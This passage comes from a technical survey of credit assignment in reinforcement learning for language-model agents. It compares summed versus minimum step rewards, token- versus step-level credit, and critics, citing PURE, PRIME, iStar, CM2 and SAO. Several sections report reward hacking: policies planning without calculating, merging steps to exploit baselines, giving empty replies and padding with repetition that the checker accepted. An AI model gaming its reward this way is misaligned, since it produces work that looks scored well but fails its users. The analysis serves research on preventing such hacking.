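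Even a fixed potential preserves only the best policies, and it can still change how training reaches them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode and sets the potential to zero, the same value as at the goal. At half the maximum distance, the fall earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns at most 0.12. The total bonus over the episode is the same whether it ends in lava or at the goal, but a learner that gives too much weight to immediate rewards may first learn to jump into the lava.

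Several methods for search agents reward the change in a score, though not always in the theorem's form. IGPO, as *IG-Search* (2026) describes it, rewards each turn for the change in the log-probability that the policy gives to the right answer. *CIGPO* (2026) measures this change with a frozen reference model, which keeps the potential fixed. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has a second model answer the question after each search and rewards the change in the quality of its answer. All three give little or no reward for finding the same evidence twice.

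However, *CIGPO* leaves out two parts of the construction. It credits each turn only with its own change, without adding later rewards, and it does not subtract the last potential at the end. If the reference model scores a misleading passage too highly, the turn that found it keeps the bonus even when the final answer is wrong. *HarnessMDP* (2026) keeps the exact form and proves the invariance for the controller of a language-model agent, but its experiments set the potential to zero, so they do not test it.

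In written mathematics, *Rewarding Progress* (2024) combines the outcome reward with a reward for each step. The step reward is the change in a different model's chance of success when it finishes the solution from that point. If that model is capable, a step that only restates the question doesn't change its chance of success, so the step reward is zero.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

The most direct attack on the sum is PURE, a method from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference. All its experiments concern single written solutions in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues start from a mismatch. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, but during training they add the scores up. PURE uses the minimum in training too. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the scores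 and $w$ is the worst step, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it. Later steps get zero because they cannot change the minimum.

Existing training software adds rewards up, so PURE changes the rewards before the software sees them:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

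The fraction is a softmax over the negated scores, so the weights are positive, add up to one and favour the lowest scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step gets zero, so the ordinary sum equals the minimum score. Cheng and colleagues used $T=0.1$.

A solution might have a sensible plan, a wrong calculation and a conclusion that follows from the wrong result. The returns below are calculated before any baseline is subtracted.

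| Step | Score | Return, sum form | Transformed score, $T=0.1$ | Return, min form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.60 | −0.6 |
| Conclusion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The sum form encourages the plan and discourages the calculation, so the policy can improve its return by planning more and calculating less, whereas the min form discourages both. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real nine-step solution with a wrong answer. The sum gave the solution's three planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the transformed scores gave every step a negative return, with the lowest at the first mistake.

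The main experiments used a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K to train three policies on about 8,000 problems. The table gives each run's average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests at its best checkpoint.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Verified answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
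| PRM only, min form | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, min form, plus verified answers on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum form, training collapsed at update 25, whether or not it included the verified answers. By update 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's. On one of the tests, training with the min form reached the same accuracy as training with verified answers alone in about 30% as many updates.

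The combined reward's average of 53.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60%. The gap is nine of the test's 40 problems. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0 for the combined reward, 45.4 for the PRM alone and 45.3 for verified answers. The combined reward's advantage is more convincing on the other two models, where it still leads the PRM alone by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

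Summing step scores rewards the wrong steps and also produces much larger returns, which could destabilise training on their own. Either effect could explain why training with the sum collapsed. The comparison in *Stop Summation* changes both at once, so it does not separate the two effects. Rescaled scores also failed in the 2024 runs of Gao, Xu and colleagues, which suggests that the size of the returns is not the only cause, though their setup was different.

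### PURE's three kinds of hacking

Cheng and colleagues sort the reward hacking they saw into three kinds, each with its own cause. In the first, the policy plans without solving the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never worked out a number. The PRM gives higher scores to planning than to risky calculation, and summing the step scores widens that gap.

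Another policy learned to write its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that the software uses to separate steps. It did this because the baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions at every step. If two solutions each earn 0.5 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a ten-step solution ends up at −0.5 and a one-step solution at +0.4. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline computed over tokens and divided by the maximum length, which is the same for every solution.

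The last kind is an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues trace it to the PRM scoring each step from the text so far, so the score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing will follow. Using the minimum step score adds another incentive to leave steps out. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, so padding isn't rewarded, but omitting a risky step can raise it if the other scores stay the same. In the three-step example, the plan alone has a minimum of 0.8, higher than that of a complete, correct solution whose calculation scores 0.7. This fits the run by Tiwari and colleagues in which a policy trained on the lowest step score answered every problem with one empty sentence.

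When the PRM was the only reward, this kind of hacking eventually appeared in every run. In the run behind the 49.3 average, the PRM's reward kept rising around update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits the minimum with suppressing reward hacking, but the training curves show only that hacking was delayed from update 25 to update 270. Cheng and colleagues call hacking inevitable when training relies on the PRM alone. On this point, their data fit the view of researchers who expect any learned scorer to fail eventually.

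Stable training seems to have required both the min form and verified answers. Training stayed stable in the main experiment when the two were combined, but not when verified answers were used with the sum form or when the min form was used without them. Even with both, training collapsed at update 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores on Qwen2.5-7B. The collapse came within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that ended in a right answer. The answer checker accepted these solutions, and the PRM had not learned to penalise repetition. Giving such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

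### Agents that recover from bad steps

Using the minimum step score suits mathematics because one wrong line usually spoils a solution, but an agent can often undo its mistakes. For example, the shopping agent might click on a sandal, go back and buy the right shoe. If the scorer marks the sandal click as an error with a score of −0.6, and no other step scores lower, this attempt has the same minimum as one that buys the sandal. A scorer that estimates the chance of success would give the two attempts different minimums, because that chance drops to zero when the agent buys the sandal. But the clicks that repaired the mistake would still get a return of zero, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is less than the sandal click gets.

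*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. The study compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training on outcomes, with both versions acting from the same situations. One task was FrozenLake, a grid game in which the exact value of every move can be computed. The other was a programming task in which tests scored the code at every turn.

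| Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, right after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an inserted error, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an inserted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Most of the benefit of training came from recovering after errors and acting better late in a trajectory, while the average step did not improve. When a trajectory is scored by its lowest step score, these improvements earn no credit if they come after the worst step.

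The same results also give a reason to use the minimum. Zhu and colleagues warn that a tendency to make errors and repair them is dangerous when an action is irreversible, such as a payment or a database change. If an agent deletes the wrong records, acting well afterwards does little good, so it makes sense in such cases to judge a trajectory by its worst step. The choice of rule may depend on how many of its mistakes the agent can undo.

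No published experiment appears to have trained a multi-step agent on the minimum of its step scores, so both arguments remain untested. Rewarding changes in value fits recovery better, because an agent that goes back from the sandal regains the reward it lost by opening it. This still requires good estimates of value. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues found that rewards based on exact values made agents much more reliable when they had few moves. On BFCL, a test of tool use for which no exact values exist, they found that neither PPO nor GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same situation, did better than plain GRPO under tight turn limits.

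## The view that very fine step signals bring more noise than information

A step scorer that is right on average and hard to exploit can still make training worse through random error. Each error changes the update slightly, and some researchers argue that the harm grows as the scored units shrink. Liu and colleagues consider token-level rewards too fine for agents and say that such rewards add variance as trajectories get longer. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which trains models for conversations such as mathematics tutoring, makes the same criticism of token rewards derived from one final result.

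### How scorer errors add up

Suppose a trajectory has $n$ units, which can be steps or tokens. Let $\psi_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of unit $t$. The scorer adds an independent random error $\varepsilon_t$ to each score, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If training credits each unit with the sum of all scores from that unit to the end, the errors add this term to the update:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\psi_t\,(\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_n)$$

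The first unit's credit contains $n$ errors, with a total variance of $ns^2$, while the last unit's credit contains only one. Whatever the agent has done so far, $\psi_t$ averages zero over its possible next choices, which is also why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The terms for different units are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. If $G$ is the average squared length of $\psi_t$, scorer noise contributes

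$$G s^2\,\big(n+(n-1)+\dots+1\big)=G s^2\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

to the gradient variance. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks, arrives at the same kind of product. It splits the variance of the policy gradient into the average squared gradient and the variance of the credit.

A step's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so in a trajectory of 20 steps with 50 tokens each, $G$ is 50 times as large for a step as for a token, and 1,000 times as large for the whole trajectory. The table's unit for the noise term is one token's $G$ multiplied by the error variance of one trajectory score. The last column assumes that a step score has 1/20 of that error variance and a token score 1/1,000.

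| Unit that gets a score | Number of units | Every score equally noisy | Errors shrink with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step | 20 | 10,500 | 525 |
| Token | 1,000 | 500,500 | 500.5 |

If a token's score is as noisy as a step's, moving from steps to tokens multiplies the noise term by about 48. If the error variance per token is 50 times smaller, the term falls by about 5%. Finer scoring then spreads the same total error over more tokens, and errors in earlier scores don't affect later tokens.

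Which column applies depends on the scorer. A language model that rates every token separately might make errors of similar size for tokens and steps. With implicit rewards, a step's reward is exactly the sum of its tokens' rewards, so the last column applies if token errors are independent. Token-level and step-level credit are then nearly equally noisy, which makes it less obvious why token-level implicit rewards should be much worse.

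The calculation makes the strong assumption that every token has the same $G$. A token that the policy was almost certain to write has a gradient close to zero and adds hardly any noise, while *From Outcomes to Actions* describes rare actions whose very large gradients amplify any error in their credit. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are, since a scorer that overrates one sentence for its style will probably overrate the next. If the rewards are changes in estimated value, most errors cancel in the sum, so each unit's credit contains the errors of only two estimates and the noise grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$.

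Some methods credit each unit only with its own score. The noise term is then $Gs^2n$, which is the same for steps and tokens if their scores are equally noisy. But smaller units carry less signal. Suppose a good search earns a reward of 1 with an equally large error (standard deviation 1), and its 50 tokens split the reward and the error variance equally. Each token then earns 0.02 with an error of about 0.14, which is about seven times its reward.

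### How normalisation enlarges small errors

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained an agent to make slide presentations and analysed what this does to a noisy reward. They treat the observed reward as the true reward plus an error and define the signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\text{variance of the true rewards in the group}}{\text{variance of the errors}}$$

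Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 whatever the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and errors account for roughly $1/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ of that variance. At an SNR of ¼, about 80% of the variance is noise. If all the attempts in a group are equally good, the advantages are entirely noise, yet they change the policy as much as advantages from a group with real differences.

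Kumar and Arunachalam trained with groups of two, where the effect is most extreme, because the better-scored attempt always gets +1 and the other −1. Suppose two purchases in the web store are truly worth 0.80 and 0.81, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The scorer then ranks them in the wrong order about 44% of the time, and the worse purchase gets +1. Two purchases worth 0.2 and 0.8 get the same ±1, although the scorer would almost always rank them correctly. Without the division, the first pair would typically get about ±0.03 and the second about ±0.3, so the unreliable comparison would have little effect.

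Normalisation can also cancel the benefit of small errors. If token scores vary little, dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the signal and the errors by the same factor. Many methods then add the result to an advantage based on the outcome, so a faint, noisy score can carry as much weight as the difference between success and failure.

Kumar and Arunachalam reduce the noise by averaging six kinds of reward, three of which involve almost no randomness. They estimate an error of about 0.03 for the average, against 0.10 for a single rating by a language model. Averaging helps only if it shrinks the real differences between attempts by less than it shrinks the error.

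### Token-level rewards in PRIME

The best-known token-level method is PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Their experiments concern single written solutions to mathematics and programming problems. PRIME uses the implicit rewards proposed in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) and computes one for every token. For token $y_t$, given the text before it, the reward is

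$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The token rewards add up to the scorer's overall reward for the solution. Training raises this total for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

The token rewards might be noisy because the outcome fixes only their total, and many ways of dividing that total among hundreds of tokens fit the same outcomes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* cites a theoretical analysis which found that token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data as well as an explicit scorer but often generalise poorly.

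PRIME trains the scorer and the policy together. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks the answers, and the scorer learns from those marks. The policy then learns from the sum of two returns, one based on the checked answer and the other on the token rewards from the current token to the end. In the main experiments, the scorer and the reference model start as the same model, so every token reward starts at zero. Cui and colleagues found that a fixed scorer lost accuracy during training, while scorers that kept learning from the policy's new solutions gained accuracy.

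PRIME ended with a training reward 6.9% higher than RLOO trained on answers alone, and it matched RLOO's level in 40% as many updates, though each update took 28% longer (680 seconds against 531). Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME's training curve as less variable. Their evidence on variance therefore favours token-level rewards for written solutions.

Another of their comparisons raises a doubt about how much the token-level detail contributed. Write $v_t$ for the total of the implicit rewards before token $t$, $v_{\mathrm{end}}$ for the total over the whole solution and $r_o$ for the reward for the answer. The comparison tried the same scorer in two roles:

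- As a source of reward, it gave each token the credit $r_o+v_{\mathrm{end}}-v_t$.
- As a critic that supplies the baseline, it gave each token the credit $r_o-v_t$.

The first formula did much better than the second, which did no better than a conventional critic. That critic gave no improvement over the plain outcome reward. The two formulas differ only by $v_{\mathrm{end}}$, which is the same for every token in a solution, so much of the gain may come from a second assessment of the whole solution, and less from credit for individual tokens. A run with the credit $r_o+v_{\mathrm{end}}$ would help separate the two effects, but the comparison did not include one.

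### Step-level rewards in iStar

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to agents in a method called iStar, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They made the whole step the unit. Let $a_t$ be the agent's output at step $t$ and $h_t$ everything it has seen up to that point. The step's reward is

$$r_\phi(h_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

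The comparison model $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy's previous version, whereas PRIME uses a fixed model. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, an action receives a reward of $0.05\times\ln 2$, or about 0.035, if the scorer assigns it twice the probability that $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ did.

The scorer learns from pairs of trajectories for the same task, a better one $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$. It minimises

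$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau^+}r_\phi(h_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in\tau^-}r_\phi(h_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the rewards in a successful purchase add up to 0.3 and those in a failed one to −0.1. The difference of 0.4 gives the correct ranking a probability of about 60%, and training raises it. This is a multi-step form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from comparisons. It can use any ranking of trajectories, whereas PRIME needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong.

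In the shopping experiments, the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks before every update. The scorer and the policy both learned from these attempts, so the scorer kept seeing the policy's current behaviour. The policy's advantage is a sum of two parts:

$$A(a_t)=A^{E}(\tau)+\alpha\,A^{S}(a_t)$$

The episode advantage $A^E$ compares an attempt's outcome with the outcomes of the other attempts at the task. The step advantage $A^S$ compares a step's own reward with the rewards of all steps in those attempts, without adding the rewards of later steps. With $\alpha=1$, as in the main experiments, a click on the wrong sandal in a successful purchase might get +1 for the outcome and −1.4 for the step. The total is −0.4, so training discourages the click while still encouraging most of the other steps in the purchase.

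Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on WebShop with several methods. The averages below come from three runs each.

| Method | Learned reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | None, outcome only | 77.4 ± 1.1 |
| PRIME | Per token | 81.5 ± 1.8 |
| RLOO with iStar | Per step | 86.5 ± 2.8 |

The methods ranked in the same order in single runs with a smaller policy of 1.5 billion parameters, with RLOO at 71.9%, PRIME at 74.2% and iStar at 80.5%. But PRIME and iStar also differ in how they train the scorer, which comparison model they use and how they compute credit, so these results don't isolate the effect of granularity.

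A second experiment tested this view more directly by changing one part of iStar at a time. It used WebShop and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent sees pictures of a room and pushes boxes onto targets. Each figure is the success rate in a single run.

| Version | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards merged with the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
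| Token-level rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Step-level rewards, advantages added (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Token-level rewards beat outcome-only training on both tasks, by 5.4 points on WebShop, so their benefit outweighed any noise they added. Step-level rewards scored another 7.1 points higher. However, the merged version also used step-level rewards and scored slightly below the token-level one. It added the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages, while iStar normalises the two separately and then adds them. How the two signals are combined seems to matter at least as much as whether rewards are given per token or per step.

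The result also depends on tuning. Liu and colleagues tried seven combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the step-level version on WebShop, and success ranged from 78.1% to 89.1%. The ablation uses the best of the seven, and two of the others did worse than the token-level version. They report no such search for token-level rewards, which might have improved with a different $\alpha$. Adding a KL divergence penalty to the step-level version cut its success to 82.8%, almost as large a drop as switching to token-level rewards. The same step-level setup averaged 86.5% over three runs, so its single run in the ablation was probably lucky.

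Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to variance. Their evidence is a set of validation curves in which PRIME starts about as well as iStar on WebShop but then stagnates and fluctuates sharply. They report no measurements of gradient variance in the main text or appendix. Curves can also fluctuate because the update steps are too large, the validation set is small or the policy is starting to exploit the scorer. In longer runs, outcome-only RLOO also became unstable, so instability was not confined to token-level rewards. Final results varied less across runs for PRIME than for iStar, which doesn't support the explanation either, although three runs are too few to measure spread well.

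Calculating gradient variance for the token-level and step-level versions of iStar would directly test Liu and colleagues' explanation. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) does this calculation for language models trained on outcome rewards, and reports that high variance leads to a sudden surge in gradient size and then to collapse.

Their theory also doesn't establish that step-level rewards have lower variance. An earlier version of the paper, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presented the step rewards as potential-based shaping and argued that bounded rewards make the gradient stable. The published version drops the shaping claim. The earlier argument showed that the step rewards add up to a measure of the trajectory's quality, but iStar credits each step only with its own reward, so the cancellation behind the shaping theorem doesn't apply.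 Bounding the rewards also wouldn't show that step-level rewards are less noisy than token-level ones.

If rewards are noisier for tokens than for steps, iStar's credit assignment may be the reason. When each unit gets only its own reward, tokens lose the averaging that happens inside a step, as in the search example with 50 tokens. The paper doesn't specify how the ablation's token-level version turned rewards into advantages, so it's unclear whether this explains the result.

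In the third task, SOTOPIA, agents pursue private goals in conversation, and GPT-4o rates their success from 0 to 10. In the hard scenarios, the agent's rating when talking to a copy of itself rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 with iStar, or about 2%. With GPT-4o as the partner, it rose from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 7%. The paper reports these gains as up to 14% and 48%, but those figures correspond to differences of 0.14 and 0.48 points. Training the policy directly on preferred conversations, without reinforcement learning, reached only 6.68 when the agent talked to a copy of itself. PRIME cannot run on this task because the ratings are not simply right or wrong, so the SOTOPIA results cannot be used to compare token-level and step-level rewards.

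### Detailed criteria and coarse credit in CM2

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a different kind of scorer in *CM2*, where they trained agents to use software tools in conversations with users. Their "turn" runs from a user's message to the agent's reply and can contain several tool calls, each of which is a step.

Many of these conversations have no single right result, so the reward comes from checklists. GPT-5 reads an existing conversation and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn. In one conversation, a user wants to buy a van but the payments exceed a limit of $500. One question on the checklist is whether the agent suggests a cheaper option instead of writing the caption the user wanted. Each question has an explicit condition for passing, a weight and, where needed, other questions that the agent must satisfy first. During training, a second language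 model judges after every step which questions the agent has now satisfied.

Zhang and colleagues used the same verdicts to assign credit in three ways:

- *Per trajectory:* all steps share one advantage, based on the weighted share of questions passed, averaged over the turns.
- *Per turn:* the steps in a turn share an advantage that compares this turn with the same turn in other attempts.
- *Per step:* a step gets credit for each question that was open at that point and that the agent satisfied then or later, minus the share of attempts in the group that satisfied it.

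On the validation set, the checklist reward at first rose fastest with credit per step, then per turn, then per trajectory. The order later reversed, as training with finer credit collapsed earlier and more severely, while training with one advantage per trajectory stayed more stable and kept improving.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewards should be "Sparse in assignment; Dense in criteria". Detailed criteria help because a judge can answer a narrow question with a stated condition more consistently than it can rate a whole conversation. Assigning one reward to the whole trajectory then lets the remaining errors average out. If a conversation has four turns with five equally weighted questions each, one wrong verdict changes the trajectory's reward by 0.05. With credit per step, the same error can change a step's credit by a full point if no other question is open at that step, and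 it can affect every earlier step where that question was open. Averaging also shrinks the effect of a correct verdict, but a good conversation tends to pass many questions at once, while independent errors partly cancel.

With credit assigned per trajectory, groups of 48 attempts per task also gave consistently higher reward than groups of 24. This fits the noise explanation, although more attempts also give the policy more experience to learn from.

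Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to judging errors that enter the update more often with finer credit, and they add that normalisation within a group can amplify these errors. The claim about normalisation fits poorly with their training details, because they set the standard deviation in GRPO's denominator to 1 and so did not divide by the group's spread. If they used this setting for all three versions, that division could not have amplified the errors and caused the collapse. More frequent errors could still have caused it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the judge's error rate or the gradient variance.

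Reward hacking in its usual form is a less likely cause. In Choudhury's household game, the score kept rising while success fell, but in CM2 the checklist reward itself collapsed, which looks more like unstable training.

Another explanation is the rule for assigning credit per step, which rewards every step taken while a question was open if the agent eventually satisfied that question. If the agent makes three pointless tool calls before the right one, all four can get the same positive credit. This error is systematic and would remain even with a perfect judge. The two sides of the comparison therefore differ in which behaviour training encourages, as well as in the size of the unit.

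The final model was trained with credit per trajectory and groups of 48. It started as an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate example conversations. Training raised its average on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, from 18.6% to 26.8%, and its score on ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, from 56.2 to 68.2. These results show that coarse credit with detailed criteria can train an agent well, but the benchmark results do not include the models trained with finer credit.

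Zhang and colleagues expect that credit per step could keep its fast start without the early collapse if the rewards were less noisy, and they suggest using stronger judges or a majority vote among several verdicts. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three verdicts is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting would not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

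## The view that finer credit helps when it is well estimated

In CM2, training with per-step credit learned fastest before it collapsed, and in iStar, step-level rewards beat training on outcomes alone. Both results are compatible with the idea that poor credit estimates cause the harm, regardless of how finely credit is assigned. Another argument for finer credit is that the usual alternative, one outcome shared by every step, is also a noisy signal.

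### The noise in one shared outcome

Zhang's survey of credit assignment supports this view with a short calculation. GRPO multiplies the gradients of all $T$ steps by the same random number, the outcome $R$ minus a baseline, so the variance of the update grows as $T\cdot\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for a pass-or-fail task of 100 turns than for a single response.

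A comparison with perfect credit shows where such a factor could come from. Let $V(s_1)$ be the policy's chance of success at the start of a task and $A_t$ the true advantage of step $t$. If the environment involves no chance, the steps account for the whole difference between the outcome and what was expected:

$$R-V(s_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Var}(A_t)$$

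The variances add because each advantage averages zero regardless of what came before it. If $G$ is again the average squared length of a step's gradient, the update has a variance of about $G\,T\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$ with a shared outcome and about $G\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$ with true advantages. For a 15-step purchase, shared outcomes would need about 15 times as many trajectories for the same precision.

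Like the earlier calculation of scorer noise, this one assumes the same $G$ at every step. If the agent is almost certain what to do at most steps, the factor shrinks to roughly the number of real choices. If the agent varies its wording a lot in ways that don't affect the outcome, the factor can exceed $T$. Zhang's survey later makes a similar qualification, that no multiplier depends on length alone. It also describes CARL, which updates only the actions about which the policy is most uncertain. CARL matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, which suggests that many steps in its tasks contributed little to learning.

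Nobody has the true advantages, of course. The practical question is how much of this reduction survives when a model has to estimate them.

### A critic that predicts at every token

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to a learned critic. Its method, SAO, is part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and by then the policy may have changed. SAO makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it ends. It needs the critic to provide the baseline because there is no group of attempts whose rewards can be averaged.

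As in PPO, the critic makes a prediction at every token. SAO then computes advantages with a standard formula, generalized advantage estimation, shown here without discounting:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the change in the prediction, plus any reward that arrives at that point. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later changes get. In an agent's trajectory, the environment's replies sit between the policy's own tokens. SAO skips them, going straight from the last token of one action to the first token of the next. This removes predictions made in the middle of text that the policy didn't write. Hou and colleagues say that it filters out the environment's randomness, but some of that randomness still affects the credit. If a live website happens to return a better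 page, the next prediction is higher and the preceding action gets the credit.

The value of $\lambda$ determines whether a critic's errors only add noise, as errors in a baseline do, or change the training target, as errors in a reward do. The table assumes a 15-step task in which each step determines an equal share of the outcome. Noise is measured relative to the true advantages, assuming perfect predictions.

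| Credit for step $t$ | Noise | Effect of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ minus the task's average | 15 | None, as there are no predictions |
| $R-V(s_t)$, from $\lambda=1$ | 8 | More noise |
| $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, from $\lambda=0$ | 1 | A changed target |

Even a perfect baseline removes only about half the noise, because the outcome still depends on everything that happens in later steps. Replacing the outcome with the prediction at the next step reduces noise much more, but if that prediction is too high for a page, the action that led to the page gets too much credit, much as it would under a PRM.

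SAO sets $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$ for a trajectory of length $l$. For the first token, this puts a weight of about 51% on the real outcome and 49% on the critic's later predictions, so errors in those predictions can bias the update. These errors should do less lasting harm than those of a fixed PRM, because the critic keeps training on the current policy's outcomes, which lowers inflated predictions.

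Hou and colleagues tested agents on competition mathematics, with a Python interpreter and up to 50 turns, and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with up to 300 turns. On the software bugs, SAO raised the success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same safeguard against outdated data reached 27.0%. On the mathematics tests AIME2025 and BeyondAIME, SAO reached 97.3% and 74.8%, compared with 93.5% and 70.8% for GRPO. Finer credit may not explain the whole difference, because SAO's batches also contained a greater variety of tasks. Each SAO batch covered 128 tasks once, while each GRPO batch covered 16 tasks eight times.

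SAO's results depended on the quality of its critic. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes its attention layers, whose gradients were unstable. With one update instead of two, the mathematics scores fell to 95.0% and 69.8%, and the critic's predictions explained less of the variation in outcomes. Replacing the critic with the average of a task's last eight rewards gave scores of 79.8% and 55.3%, close to those before reinforcement learning.

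Another comparison varied the unit of credit. In the step-level versions, all tokens in a step share one advantage. The step's value is either the average of the critic's predictions across the step or its prediction at the last token. Each figure is the accuracy after 400 updates.

| Unit of credit | AIME2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step, average prediction | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| Step, last-token prediction | 87.3 | 62.8 |
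| Token | 89.8 | 66.8 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that tokens give a more informative signal than steps. They report no error bars, and the 2.5-point lead on AIME2025 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems. The step-level formulas are also flawed because their baselines come from inside the step being scored, and a baseline must not depend on the output it helps to score. Suppose a search raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. With a baseline predicted before the search, its average credit is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A perfect prediction at the last token of the search is already about 0.6, so using that as the baseline gives the search almost no credit.

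Real critics capture only part of a step's effect, so some credit remains to learn from. The flaw also cannot explain everything, because the averaged version should lose less credit than the last-token version but did slightly worse. Still, a fair test would use the prediction from just before each step. Zhang's survey reports the opposite ranking for Turn-PPO, which applies PPO to whole turns and did better than its PPO baselines on WebShop and the puzzle game Sokoban.

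### Credit from the predictability of the answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress without training a critic. Its agents answer difficult questions by searching a document collection, opening documents and finding passages in them, with up to 60 tool calls. Each question has a short answer that is known during training. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how predictable that answer has become.

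Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+0.1$, and the next call earns

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap receives $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged receives zero. Tao and colleagues use a ratio because a drop of 0.1 nearly settles the question when the gap starts at 0.2 but hardly matters when it starts at 5.1.

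A search may return only links, so the answer becomes predictable only when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore credits each call with an average of its own $\delta$ and those of the next two calls, weighted in the proportions 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In this invented example, the gap starts at 4.0.

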